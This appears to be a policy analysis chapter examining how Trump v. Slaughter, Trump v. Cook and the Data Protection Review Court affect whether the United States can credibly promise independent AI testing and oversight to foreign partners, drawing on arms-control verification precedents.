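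By the time Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, most of the justices no longer believed the theory on which the protection depended. He dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes protected, arguing that the statutes were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lower courts reinstated two of them, Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees.

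In May 2025, the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Wilcox* suspended the reinstatement of two dismissed board members while their cases continued. The justices thought the government would probably show that the two boards exercised considerable executive power. They also considered it more harmful for a dismissed official to keep using that power than for a wrongly dismissed one to lose her job temporarily. *Humphrey's Executor* formally remained good law for another year, but a president could already dismiss a protected official and expect her to stay out of office during the litigation. A foreign government watching only for a final ruling would have noticed this change a year late.

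### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC had two Republican and three Democratic commissioners when Trump returned to office. He named a new chair, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned as departing chairs usually do, which left the commission evenly split. In March 2025 he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The Supreme Court then suspended her reinstatement, took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and ruled against her six to three on 29 June 2026.

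Writing for the majority, Roberts started with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The president cannot do this alone, so other officials use his power on his behalf. Roberts reasoned that if they could use it against the president's wishes, the country would in effect have several executives, and the founders had deliberately chosen one. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss these officials at will.

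He relied mainly on the first Congress for historical support. In 1789 the House deleted a clause making the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president, because the clause might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had. The House replaced it with a clause that assumed the president had that power.

The rule covers agencies that exercise executive power, which an agency does whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC writes binding rules, for example on how websites must obtain parents' consent before collecting children's data. It also investigates companies, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. The majority thought the case was not close, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

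Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. She doubted that the founders silently gave the president more power to dismiss officials than the English Crown had, since Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power. Alexander Hamilton wrote during the ratification debates that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. In her reading, the House debated in 1789 whether the president had any removal power, and left open whether Congress could limit it. She gave more weight to the practice since 1887, when Congress barred the removal of a new railway regulator's members without cause.

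She also pointed out that a president can influence a commission in many other ways. He usually picks the chair and can put pressure on the commission's budget, and the FTC's priorities had shifted with each administration even under the old rule. This weakens the claim that independent agencies escape democratic control, but it also supports the sceptics, who doubt that these agencies were ever very independent.

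The ruling leaves several questions open, including whether Congress can still protect inferior officers, who work under the head of an agency or department, from removal. Older cases allow Congress to protect some of them, and Roberts did not address those cases directly. But he quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the president down to the lowest officers, and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the same reasoning could apply to inferior officers.

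The majority also left open the question of non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. Sotomayor saw no reason to exempt them, since the Court treats judging inside the executive branch as executive power. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the majority opinion except the part that reserved such questions.

Any AI testing body would need job security for its expert staff as well as its head. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that a 2026 regulation had already removed the usual civil service protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more government posts.

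### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to fire one in the Fed's 111-year history. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Cook of claiming two homes as her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the board, to get better loan terms. Within half an hour Trump called on her to resign, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. His reason for firing her came from Pulte, whom he could dismiss at will because of *Collins v. Yellen*.

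A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to suspend that order. The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss her, though the headline of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* makes the ruling sound like a final victory for Cook. The Court held that the statute entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, none of which she had received. Trump could presumably follow that procedure and try again, and the courts would then judge whether the allegation was serious enough.

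The majority went further on some points, holding that courts may review a president's reasons for removing a governor and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. It also held that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that the question deserved more than a few paragraphs, and saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

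Roberts justified the exception by treating the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which both influenced the currency without being under a president's full control. Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791, with directors who answered only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. Roberts also noted that the Federal Reserve sets its own budget and that private regional banks help make its policy.

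His account of why Congress wanted such banks closely resembles the theory of credible commitment. Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and it realised it would have to "tie its own hands". Hamilton warned that the mere suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. Country B's ministers could say much the same about a testing institute under a president's control. But the argument protects the Federal Reserve only in combination with its history. No AI regulator can trace its history to 1791, so its defenders would have to find some other founding-era body that resembled it.

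The exception also has narrow support on the Court. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three justices who protected Cook would also have protected Slaughter, and the other four who ruled against Slaughter dissented in *Cook*, for various reasons.

### Whom can voters fire?

Supporters of presidential control cite eighteenth-century documents, but they also argue that independence lets officials use public power without answering to the public. If a president runs the government badly, Roberts wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". If five commissioners with staggered terms do so, voters can remove none of them, and the president can truthfully say the decision was not his. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary in the conservative Daily Signal, stressed that the ruling gives this control to presidents of any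 party.

Supporters also doubt that independent agencies were ever free of politics. Roberts argued that commissioners outside the president's control often become more subservient to Congress, which funds their agencies and writes their statutes. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later joined the Court and dissented in *Slaughter*. Gorsuch traced the ideal of the neutral expert to Woodrow Wilson, who as a young scholar compared the public's involvement in administration to a rustic handling delicate machinery. Humphrey seems to have owed his seat more to his Republican loyalty and timber industry connections than to expertise.

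The argument has some force when applied to AI. Suppose a former president promised country B to keep a type of medical model off the American market, and appointed every member of the commission that licenses such models. If the commission refuses to license a model that most voters want, voters could replace the president without changing a policy that affects their own hospitals. A supporter of *Slaughter* would say that a promise with so little democratic backing should not last.

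But voters judge a president on hundreds of matters at once, and few are likely to choose a candidate because of how a testing institute treats one model. A president in a second term cannot stand again, so voters can punish only the party. Elections in A also don't protect B's ministers, who have no vote in them and need accurate reports whichever party is in office. Accountability to A's voters may make those reports less accurate if the voters would rather have the model.

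### The bargain with Congress

Critics of the ruling reply that Congress granted these agencies broad powers only because presidents could not control them. If so, the Court has given presidents powers that no Congress meant them to have, rather than restoring an older balance.

There is decent evidence that Congress expected the agencies it created to have some independence. Sotomayor, who called the Court's change of course a "bait and switch", quoted a 1941 history of the commissions, which found that nobody had proposed an FTC that was not independent. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, the House added removal protections to the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to take advantage of it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Congress created many agencies after the ruling assuming they would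 have some independence.

The word "only" is probably too strong. Gorsuch acknowledged that Congress has also given sweeping powers to agencies whose heads the president could always fire at will, but he still thought it quite possible that legislators would have delegated less if they had foreseen the ruling. Roberts was not persuaded, because he thought Congress cannot acquire a president's power by holding it for a long time.

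Gorsuch worried that the powers would be hard to recover. Congress could delegate them by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto any bill that takes them back, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both houses. He also feared the powers' combined effect, since a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency but then face a hostile rule from another and a prosecution under the rules of a third.

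AI differs because Congress has not yet created a licensing regulator for it, and legislators now know that any such body would answer to the president. Some who would have trusted an independent commission with the power to block a model may refuse to give that power to the White House, and B would then have no strong regulator to rely on. Congress can still restrain an agency indirectly, for example through quorum rules, but for-cause removal protection was the simplest method.

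### noyb's inference

On the day of the ruling, the Austrian privacy group noyb applied it to an international agreement on sending personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU lets companies send this data freely under an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a foreign country protects personal data well enough. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had brought the cases that led the EU's highest court to annul two earlier adequacy decisions for the United States.

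noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the agreement has lost its basis because the Supreme Court has now held that the FTC cannot be independent. The EU's treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection. Data can flow freely to a foreign country only if that country offers "essentially equivalent" protection, so, on noyb's argument, it needs independent oversight too. The EU has accepted the FTC in that role since 2000, and by noyb's count the Commission's current decision relies on it 259 times. The group called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

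Schrems overstated the case when he said that no independent authorities remain in the United States, since the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection on the same day. That exception does little for Europeans, however, because the Federal Reserve does not police the privacy of their data. The figure of 259 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many references to the FTC may have nothing to do with who can dismiss its members. noyb raised a related objection about the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about American surveillance and gets its independence from an executive order.

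The argument's claim about the FTC's status is sound, and the rest depends on what "independent" has to mean. A defender of the agreement could point to the Securities and Exchange Commission's decades of independence in practice. That defence became harder to make in March 2025, when a president fired two FTC commissioners and cited his own priorities as the reason. It also requires the EU to rely on each president's restraint, which an independent regulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

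The inference applies well beyond data. Suppose country A has promised its partners that an independent regulator will police its AI companies, and A's highest court then holds that no such regulator can be independent. A friendlier president can leave the regulator alone but cannot stop a successor from dismissing its members. A treaty would not protect them either, at least in the United States, because American courts will not apply a treaty provision that conflicts with the Constitution.

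The damage to an agreement depends on what it requires. The testing memorandum between Britain and the United States never promised independence, so *Slaughter* did not weaken it. The Framework Convention's oversight article is loose enough that an American government could probably still ratify the treaty and claim to comply. The inference is strongest against agreements that require real independence, which gives American negotiators a reason to prefer vague ones.

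The ruling also binds only the United States, so Britain and the EU can still protect their regulators by law. But several of the companies whose models an AI agreement would most need to cover are American.

### A hypothetical American AI regulator

Suppose Congress created an AI commission whose five members served seven-year terms and could be removed only for cause, and a president promised country B that no American company would release a very capable model without the commission's licence. The table compares the powers the commission might have with those at issue in *Slaughter*. The Court has not ruled on any AI regulator, so the last column is a prediction.

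| Power of the commission | Comparison with *Slaughter* | Could Congress protect its members? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes binding safety rules for developers | The FTC's rulemaking is the same kind of power | No |
| Grants, refuses and withdraws licences | It carries out a mandate against private companies | Almost certainly not |
| Demands models and documents, and fines developers | The FTC's investigations and in-house cases are very similar | No |
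| Sues developers in federal court | Roberts placed this at the core of executive authority | No |
| Tests models that companies provide voluntarily, and reports to Congress | It resembles work that the Court has treated as an aid to Congress | Probably, if it did nothing else |
| Hears developers' appeals against another agency | It resembles the Tax Court, which the Court set aside | Uncertain |
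| Certifies test results to foreign governments | The case did not concern foreign relations, where presidents have their strongest claims | Doubtful |

The harmless items on the list would not preserve the commission's protection. What survives of the 1935 ruling protects only agencies that exercise no part of the executive power, so a single power to fine developers would probably expose all five members to removal at will. The closest existing body may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and Sotomayor named it among the agencies that the later ruling is likely to turn into ordinary parts of the executive.

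If the commission voted three to two against licensing a model that the president wanted on the market, the president could dismiss the three who voted against it. If the quorum were two, the remaining members could grant the licence the same week, much as the FTC kept operating with two Republicans. Before *Slaughter*, the dismissed members could have sued and relied on a unanimous precedent, but now they would have no case. B might not learn of the dispute until the model was released.

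In the earlier illustration, a penalty of 3 for overriding the oversight body was enough to make the founding government keep its promise. If the threat of a lawsuit accounted for 2 of those 3, the ruling removes that threat and leaves a penalty of 1. The net gain from cheating then rises to 9, which exceeds the 8 that future cooperation is worth, so even the government that made the promise would break it.

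But the commission would keep its powers, and a president could use them harshly as well as leniently. He could have it delay a licence for a company that had criticised him and grant one to a less careful rival. B would then have trouble interpreting both refusals and approvals, since either might reflect the president's friendships more than the model's risks.

Congress might try to save the testing by giving it to a separate body that only investigates and reports to legislators. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. But Congress could not safely let the testing body force companies to hand over their models, because compelling a private company is what brought the FTC under the president's control. The body would have to ask for access, and a company that expected a bad result could refuse.

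## The view that an executive can bind itself by its own rules

A president could also protect an AI testing body by issuing rules that forbid his own officials to interfere with it. The legal scholars Christakis, Propp and Swire argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that *Slaughter* leaves this protection intact, because the ruling restricts Congress, not a president who chooses to restrain himself. Their example is the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. They suggested the basis of the court's design in 2022, so they are defending their own idea. If they are right, American negotiators can still offer foreign partners oversight by an official whom the executive may not dismiss at will.

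### A court inside the Justice Department

In 2020 the EU's highest court annulled the adequacy decision then in force for the United States, partly because the official who handled surveillance complaints lacked independence and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. Any replacement for that official had to be able to give such orders. According to Christakis and colleagues, ordinary federal courts would not work because people who sue there must show a concrete injury, which many Europeans could not do. A statute creating a special tribunal would almost certainly have led to lawsuits over the status of its judges.

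President Joe Biden used his own powers instead. On 7 October 2022 he signed Executive Order 14086, which limited what the intelligence agencies may collect and required the attorney general to set up the court. The attorney general signed the necessary regulation the same day.

A European first complains to a public authority at home, which forwards the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official under the US director of national intelligence. After the officer investigates, the complainant can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the result. Three judges then examine the classified record. A lawyer with a security clearance, the special advocate, argues for the complainant's interests without representing or reporting to him. The judges can order remedies such as deleting data, and the agency must comply. Every complainant receives the same standard notice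 that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so he never learns whether anyone spied on him.

The Department of Justice's regulation *Data Protection Review Court* (2022) requires at least six judges, who serve renewable four-year terms. No new judge may have worked for the executive branch in the previous two years. The attorney general may not supervise the judges' daily work and may remove a judge only for misconduct, malfeasance, breach of security, neglect of duty or incapacity.

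The regulation protects the judges reasonably well against removal and direction, but less well against control through appointments. The attorney general appoints them to four-year terms and decides whether to renew them, so every administration can replace the whole court within one presidential term without dismissing anyone. The regulation also sets no maximum number of judges, so an attorney general who wanted to change the court faster could add some.

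### Why the executive must obey its own rules

The court's independence rests on the American *Accardi* doctrine, under which an agency must obey its own regulation until it changes it. Joseph Accardi, who had entered the United States from Canada without a visa in 1932, admitted that the government could deport him but asked it to suspend the deportation. A Justice Department regulation required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgment in deciding such requests. Accardi alleged that before the Board decided his request, the attorney general circulated a list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi.

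In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Accardi should have a chance to prove that the attorney general had dictated the immigration board's decision in his case. The majority held that the attorney general had denied himself the right to do so as long as the regulation giving the board authority to decide remained in force.

The Court applied the same principle to a president in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal had demanded tapes of Richard Nixon's conversations, and Nixon's lawyers argued that courts could not settle a dispute within the executive branch. The justices ruled unanimously against him. They held that the regulation giving the prosecutor his authority bound the executive while it remained in force, although the attorney general could in theory revoke it.

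Christakis and colleagues add a third case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency had to justify dropping a car safety rule. They infer that an attorney general could cancel the court's regulation only through the same public, reasoned procedure that its adoption required. They compare the arrangement to a tax regulation that waives a penalty for anyone who pays within 30 days. If the tax agency demands the penalty anyway, the taxpayer can go to court and win.

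The first two precedents support the general principle, but neither body was quite like the Data Protection Review Court. The immigration board's members served at the attorney general's pleasure, so Accardi's case was about whether he could direct their decisions, not whether he could remove them. The Watergate prosecutor had a stronger safeguard than the court's judges do. His regulation required the "consensus" of eight congressional leaders before anyone could remove him, whereas an attorney general needs no outsider's agreement to remove a judge of the court.

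That safeguard existed because an earlier regulation had failed. The regulation allowed the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, to be dismissed only for "extraordinary improprieties", but Nixon ordered his dismissal in October 1973. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line dismissed Cox and, three days later, revoked the regulation. A district court found the dismissal illegal, though Cox did not return. The regulation still helped make the dismissal very damaging for Nixon, who had to accept a new prosecutor with better protection amid public outrage.

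Accardi got his hearing but lost. The trial judge did not accept that the list had determined the board's decision. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the Supreme Court let that finding stand because speculation about "subconscious psychological pressures" was not enough to overturn it. The doctrine is therefore useful against an explicit order, but much less useful when officials already know what their superior wants.

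### Three grounds for exempting the court from *Slaughter*

Christakis and colleagues first argue that *Slaughter* took a power away from Congress, and that a president who limits his own removal power, or lets his attorney general limit it, loses nothing the Constitution guarantees him.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) supports this up to a point. The Supreme Court wrote that a president can always choose to restrain himself in dealing with subordinates, but cannot bind his successors by diminishing their powers. The review court's regulation passes that test because any successor can have it repealed, but this also leaves the EU with a protection that is easy to undo. The regulation and the order also restrain only the attorney general, and neither mentions dismissal by the president.

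The second ground is that *Slaughter* expressly left open whether Congress may protect judges outside the ordinary federal judiciary. The Data Protection Review Court does a judge's work, but the majority's examples were the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which Congress created by statute. The review court sits inside the Justice Department and exercises the attorney general's own authority, which makes it closer to the immigration board in *Accardi*. The justices could also still decide the open question against it.

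The third ground concerns inferior officers. The judges fit the usual description because the attorney general appoints them and their jurisdiction is narrow. *Slaughter* did not overrule the older cases that allow Congress to protect some inferior officers from removal.

That is correct, but Christakis and colleagues also state that eight justices rejected extending the ruling to inferior officers or adjudicators. The Supreme Court's opinion does not support this, because five justices left the question about adjudicators open. Christakis and colleagues also say the majority prominently affirmed *United States v. Nixon*. The majority cited it once, in a list of cases showing that a president "is not all powerful", and did not discuss regulations.

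The first ground is the strongest and is probably enough without the other two, which concern limits that Congress imposes. In 2022 many advocates insisted that only an Act of Congress could give the court real independence. Had Congress passed one, the judges' protection would now be open to attack under *Slaughter*. Christakis and colleagues think the executive route was more resilient than most people realized at the time. On their reasoning, a regulation may now protect independence better than a statute.

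### How quickly a president could undo it

A regulation may well hold up better than a statute against lawsuits that challenge the judges' protection, but it is much weaker against a president who wants to get rid of the court.

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) reports that Donald Trump revoked more than 80 on the first day of his second term. Presidents can also amend an order without revoking it. In June 2025, Trump amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed less than five months earlier, removing two of its subsections in part of a sentence (Federal Register, 2025).

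The regulation should be harder to repeal, but the way the Justice Department adopted it weakens the argument from *State Farm*. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. The department skipped all of this in 2022. According to the Federal Register's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022), the regulation was exempt because it involved foreign affairs and the department's internal organisation. It took effect on 14 October, a week after the attorney general signed it. If repeal requires only the same procedure, it could also take a week. A court might still demand reasons, but the attorney general could cite national security, on which judges tend to defer to the executive.

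| | Executive order | Justice Department regulation | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it | The president | The attorney general, whom the president can replace | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
| Likely time needed | A day | About a week, if the 2022 exemption applies again | Often a year or more |
| Must anyone give reasons? | No | Probably, if somebody can sue | No |
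| Removal protection after *Slaughter* | Probably valid until repeal | Probably valid until repeal | Invalid for heads of ordinary regulatory agencies; unsettled for some other officials |
| Power over private companies | Only what a statute already allows | Only what a statute already allows | Congress can create it |

A president might not need to change the regulation. The intelligence agencies' duty to obey the court comes from the executive order, so revoking the order would leave the judges secure in their posts but with little power. The attorney general could also withdraw the EU's status as a "qualifying state", which allows Europeans to complain. Christakis and colleagues say the conditions for that status essentially concern how well EU law protects Americans' data. But the executive order also permits withdrawal, with immediate effect, if the attorney general decides that the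 status is no longer in the national interest.

The least visible method is in the order's general provisions, which let the head of each department or agency with an intelligence arm issue guidance on how far the order applies to that arm. The court must treat this guidance as binding, so an agency it supervises can help decide what it may review. The guidance may also be classified, so the EU might never learn of it.

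Even so, the second Trump administration had not repealed either instrument when Christakis and colleagues wrote after *Slaughter*. The Department of Justice's *Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) Rules of Procedure* (2025) took effect on 19 May 2025. Changing those rules requires a quorum of six judges, so the court presumably had at least six that spring. In September 2025, a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog for the intelligence agencies, examined how the agencies were carrying out the order (*Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence*, 2025). By then Trump had dismissed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

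The order has therefore lasted under a president who revoked dozens of his predecessor's other orders. This is decent evidence that self-binding rules can outlast a change of government, but it does not show that the legal doctrine protected this one. Revoking the order would have endangered data transfers that American companies want, and Nash thought a president was unlikely to revoke it unless he wanted to end the arrangement with the EU. The court's decisions are also classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever ruled against an agency on something the administration cared about.

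### Who could sue if the executive broke the rule

In the tax example, the taxpayer knows about the penalty and has lost money. A European whose case went to improperly chosen judges would probably not know, because the standard notice is the same either way. Federal courts require a concrete injury, which made them unsuitable for surveillance complaints and would be an obstacle here too. The executive order entitles Europeans to submit complaints and obtain review, but it disclaims any other right enforceable against the United States, and the regulation contains a similar disclaimer. The European Commission has no obvious claim in an American court either.

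A judge dismissed from the Data Protection Review Court would have the best case. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the diplomat John Service, whom the secretary of state had discharged in 1951 without following the State Department's own regulations. The judge could rely on that precedent, although the government would point to the disclaimer. But the judge might not think a lawsuit worthwhile. The regulation lets judges practise law alongside their duties, so they could still earn a living after dismissal. And if the justices treated the case as they did the board members' cases in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the judge would stay out of office while it continued.

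A careful executive would avoid the lawsuit by repealing the regulation before dismissing anyone. In the earlier illustration, *k* was what a government would lose by overriding an oversight body. Suppose the government would lose 5 by dismissing a judge in breach of the regulation, but only 2 by repealing the regulation first and then dismissing the judge. It would choose repeal, so *k* is 2. That is just enough to restrain the founding government, but restraining its less friendly successor would take 6.

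### Can an executive create a tribunal independent of itself?

Some critics think the main problem is that the executive created the court, which these details don't address. Nash reports that Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who challenged the current adequacy decision, called the court a "para-judicial body" under the executive power. Justice Robert Jackson had made a similar objection in his dissent in *Accardi*. He wrote that the attorney general had created the immigration board, named its members and could review every decision, so it was neither a judicial body nor an independent agency.

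The Data Protection Review Court answers part of Jackson's objection, because the attorney general may not reverse its decisions or dismiss its judges at will. The EU's General Court accepted it as independent when it rejected Latombe's challenge in 2025, based on the judges' safeguards rather than on who had created the court. Legislatures can also abolish the tribunals they create, but Congress would need majorities in both houses to do so, while a president needs one cooperative attorney general.

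Defenders have a better reply: foreign partners can make their side of the bargain depend on the rule. Christakis and colleagues state that the Commission did this by making its adequacy decision contingent on the regulation. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, note that the Commission must continuously monitor American protection and, if necessary, suspend, amend or repeal its decision. Repealing the regulation would then put the data transfers at risk, which raises *k*. The repeal would also be public, so the EU would know at once.

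This reply works best against open repeal and does little about classified guidance or a gradual replacement of the judges. It also requires a partner willing to carry out its threat. Dvoretzky and colleagues think the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision even after *Slaughter*, because it has repeatedly approved transfers to the United States over the objections of privacy regulators and activists. An American president who also expects this has less to fear from weakening the court.

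### An AI testing body built the same way

Suppose a president signed an order creating an AI testing board in the Commerce Department, and a regulation gave its members four-year terms and protection from removal without cause. The board could start work without waiting for Congress. While the regulation stood, its members would probably have valid protection against the commerce secretary. Congress apparently can no longer guarantee valid protection to the heads of a licensing commission. Country B could also announce that it would stop accepting the board's reports if the regulation changed.

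But the board would have little power over AI companies. The Data Protection Review Court can give binding orders because the intelligence agencies work for the president, who has told them to obey. He can compel private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic only where a statute lets him. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to make developers report the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department's testing institute carried on, but it has had to rely on companies' cooperation. The model is therefore better suited to checking the government's own AI, such as the facial recognition its police use.

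An AI testing board would also be difficult to fund. It would cost far more than the Data Protection Review Court, which needs a small number of judges and some administrative help from a Justice Department office. A president cannot appropriate that money by executive order. The board would also need a right to publish, which the court does not have. The court's standard notice may satisfy a legal requirement to answer a complainant, but it would not help a health minister in country B decide whether a model is safe for hospitals.

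The speed of repeal would matter more in AI than in surveillance. A president who wanted to give a favoured company a six-week head start could have the regulation repealed in the first week and the board's members dismissed in the second. Country B could at least read about the repeal before the model came out.

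## The view that shared interest and outside checking matter more than independence

Some scholars of international relations would say that Country B's chance to notice the repeal matters more than the regulation itself. In their view, governments keep an agreement as long as they gain from it and expect their partners to catch them if they cheat, and it matters much less who runs the national regulator or who can dismiss its head. The best evidence for this view comes from arms control, where rivals who did not trust each other's officials kept some agreements for decades. AI agreements are harder to check, because outsiders can see the data centres but very little of what companies do inside them.

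### Cooperation without trust

Robert Keohane set out the basic argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). No world government can force states to keep their promises, but states that deal with each other year after year can punish a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation. International institutions help mainly by giving each state better information about what the others are doing.

In *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, named partners trade things of roughly equal value, such as one inspection visit for another. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state does its share and expects decent treatment over time, without keeping an exact tally. An agreement to limit the number of advanced chips could rely on specific reciprocity. Country A's testing promise needs more diffuse reciprocity, because nobody can say how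 many honest tests in A are worth a month's delay for B's developers.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated terms that suit them. They thought most breaches have fairly innocent causes, such as ambiguous text, a government without the staff to do what it promised, or changes that take longer than expected. They recommended clearing up disputes and helping struggling governments, and thought sanctions were rarely worth the trouble. Their account fits a testing institute that misses a deadline because it cannot hire engineers, but not a president who fires the institute's director over an unwelcome finding, since he understands the promise and could keep it.

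George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with agreements, but in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) they doubted that this proves much. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Shallow agreements are easy to keep. For example, compliance with the 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed has been excellent, but no navy seems to have had a strong desire to put them there. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishments.

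Some invented numbers show how depth and detection interact. Suppose that under an agreement of depth d, each country gains 2d in every period of mutual restraint but could gain d² by cheating once, because a secret lead is more valuable the more the others hold back. With the discount factor of 0.8 from the earlier illustration, future cooperation is worth 8d. If no oversight body adds a further deterrent, the countries keep the agreement as long as d² ≤ 8d, so the deepest agreement they can sustain has d = 8. If cheating is detected three periods late, that maximum falls by about half.

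Downs and his colleagues seem to have the stronger argument where AI is concerned. Governments can abide by a statement of intent about safety science for years without giving up anything. A promise to hold back a model while a rival launches its own would be deep in their sense, but no such promise has yet been tested in an AI agreement.

### Inspectors who work for the other side

The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, handled distrust by letting each side inspect the other. The first treaty allowed routine and short-notice visits, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). At certain sites, inspectors from the other country kept watch around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to hide a banned item. Each side also monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's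 satellites.

The American inspectors came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which was part of the Defense Department. The agency was not independent of the executive and did not need to be, because Washington and Moscow each wanted inspectors who were loyal to their own government and strict with the other. A domestic oversight body needs independence because its government may want a lenient finding, whereas a government inspecting another country wants an accurate one.

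Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. Three had inspections, and two relied on what members chose to share.

| Agreement | Who checks | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency | An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002; inspectors then found Iran in breach |
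| START treaties | Each side's inspectors and satellites | The two sides settled disputes under the first treaty by diplomacy; Russia halted inspections under the last one in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed inspections, and lost some of its rights as a member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Nobody; members share information and decide by consensus | Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |
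| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody; members report on themselves and consult | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. The comparison between the nuclear and biological agreements supports them, but less directly than it first appears, because people with inside knowledge, rather than inspectors, exposed both the Iranian and the Soviet programmes. Once Iran's programme was exposed, however, the nuclear agency could send inspectors, and its findings led to sanctions and eventually a deal, while the biological convention had no inspectors to send.

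Five cases also cannot show that inspections caused the better results, because states may accept inspectors mainly where there is something easy to count, such as missiles, and where they already intend to comply. The United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. AI companies could object to foreign inspectors in their laboratories for the same reason, and their objection would be at least as justified.

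Foreign inspectors also depend on the executive, because it can refuse them entry. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, in August 2022. It suspended its participation the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits. Satellites could still count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors had been able to check. The treaty expired in February 2026. Still, the United States knew at once that inspections had ended, whereas a government may not learn for years that its partner has quietly replaced the staff of a testing institute.

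### What outsiders could check in AI

Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which outsiders can count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain for these chips with the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. A registry of who buys each chip would therefore start with very few sellers.

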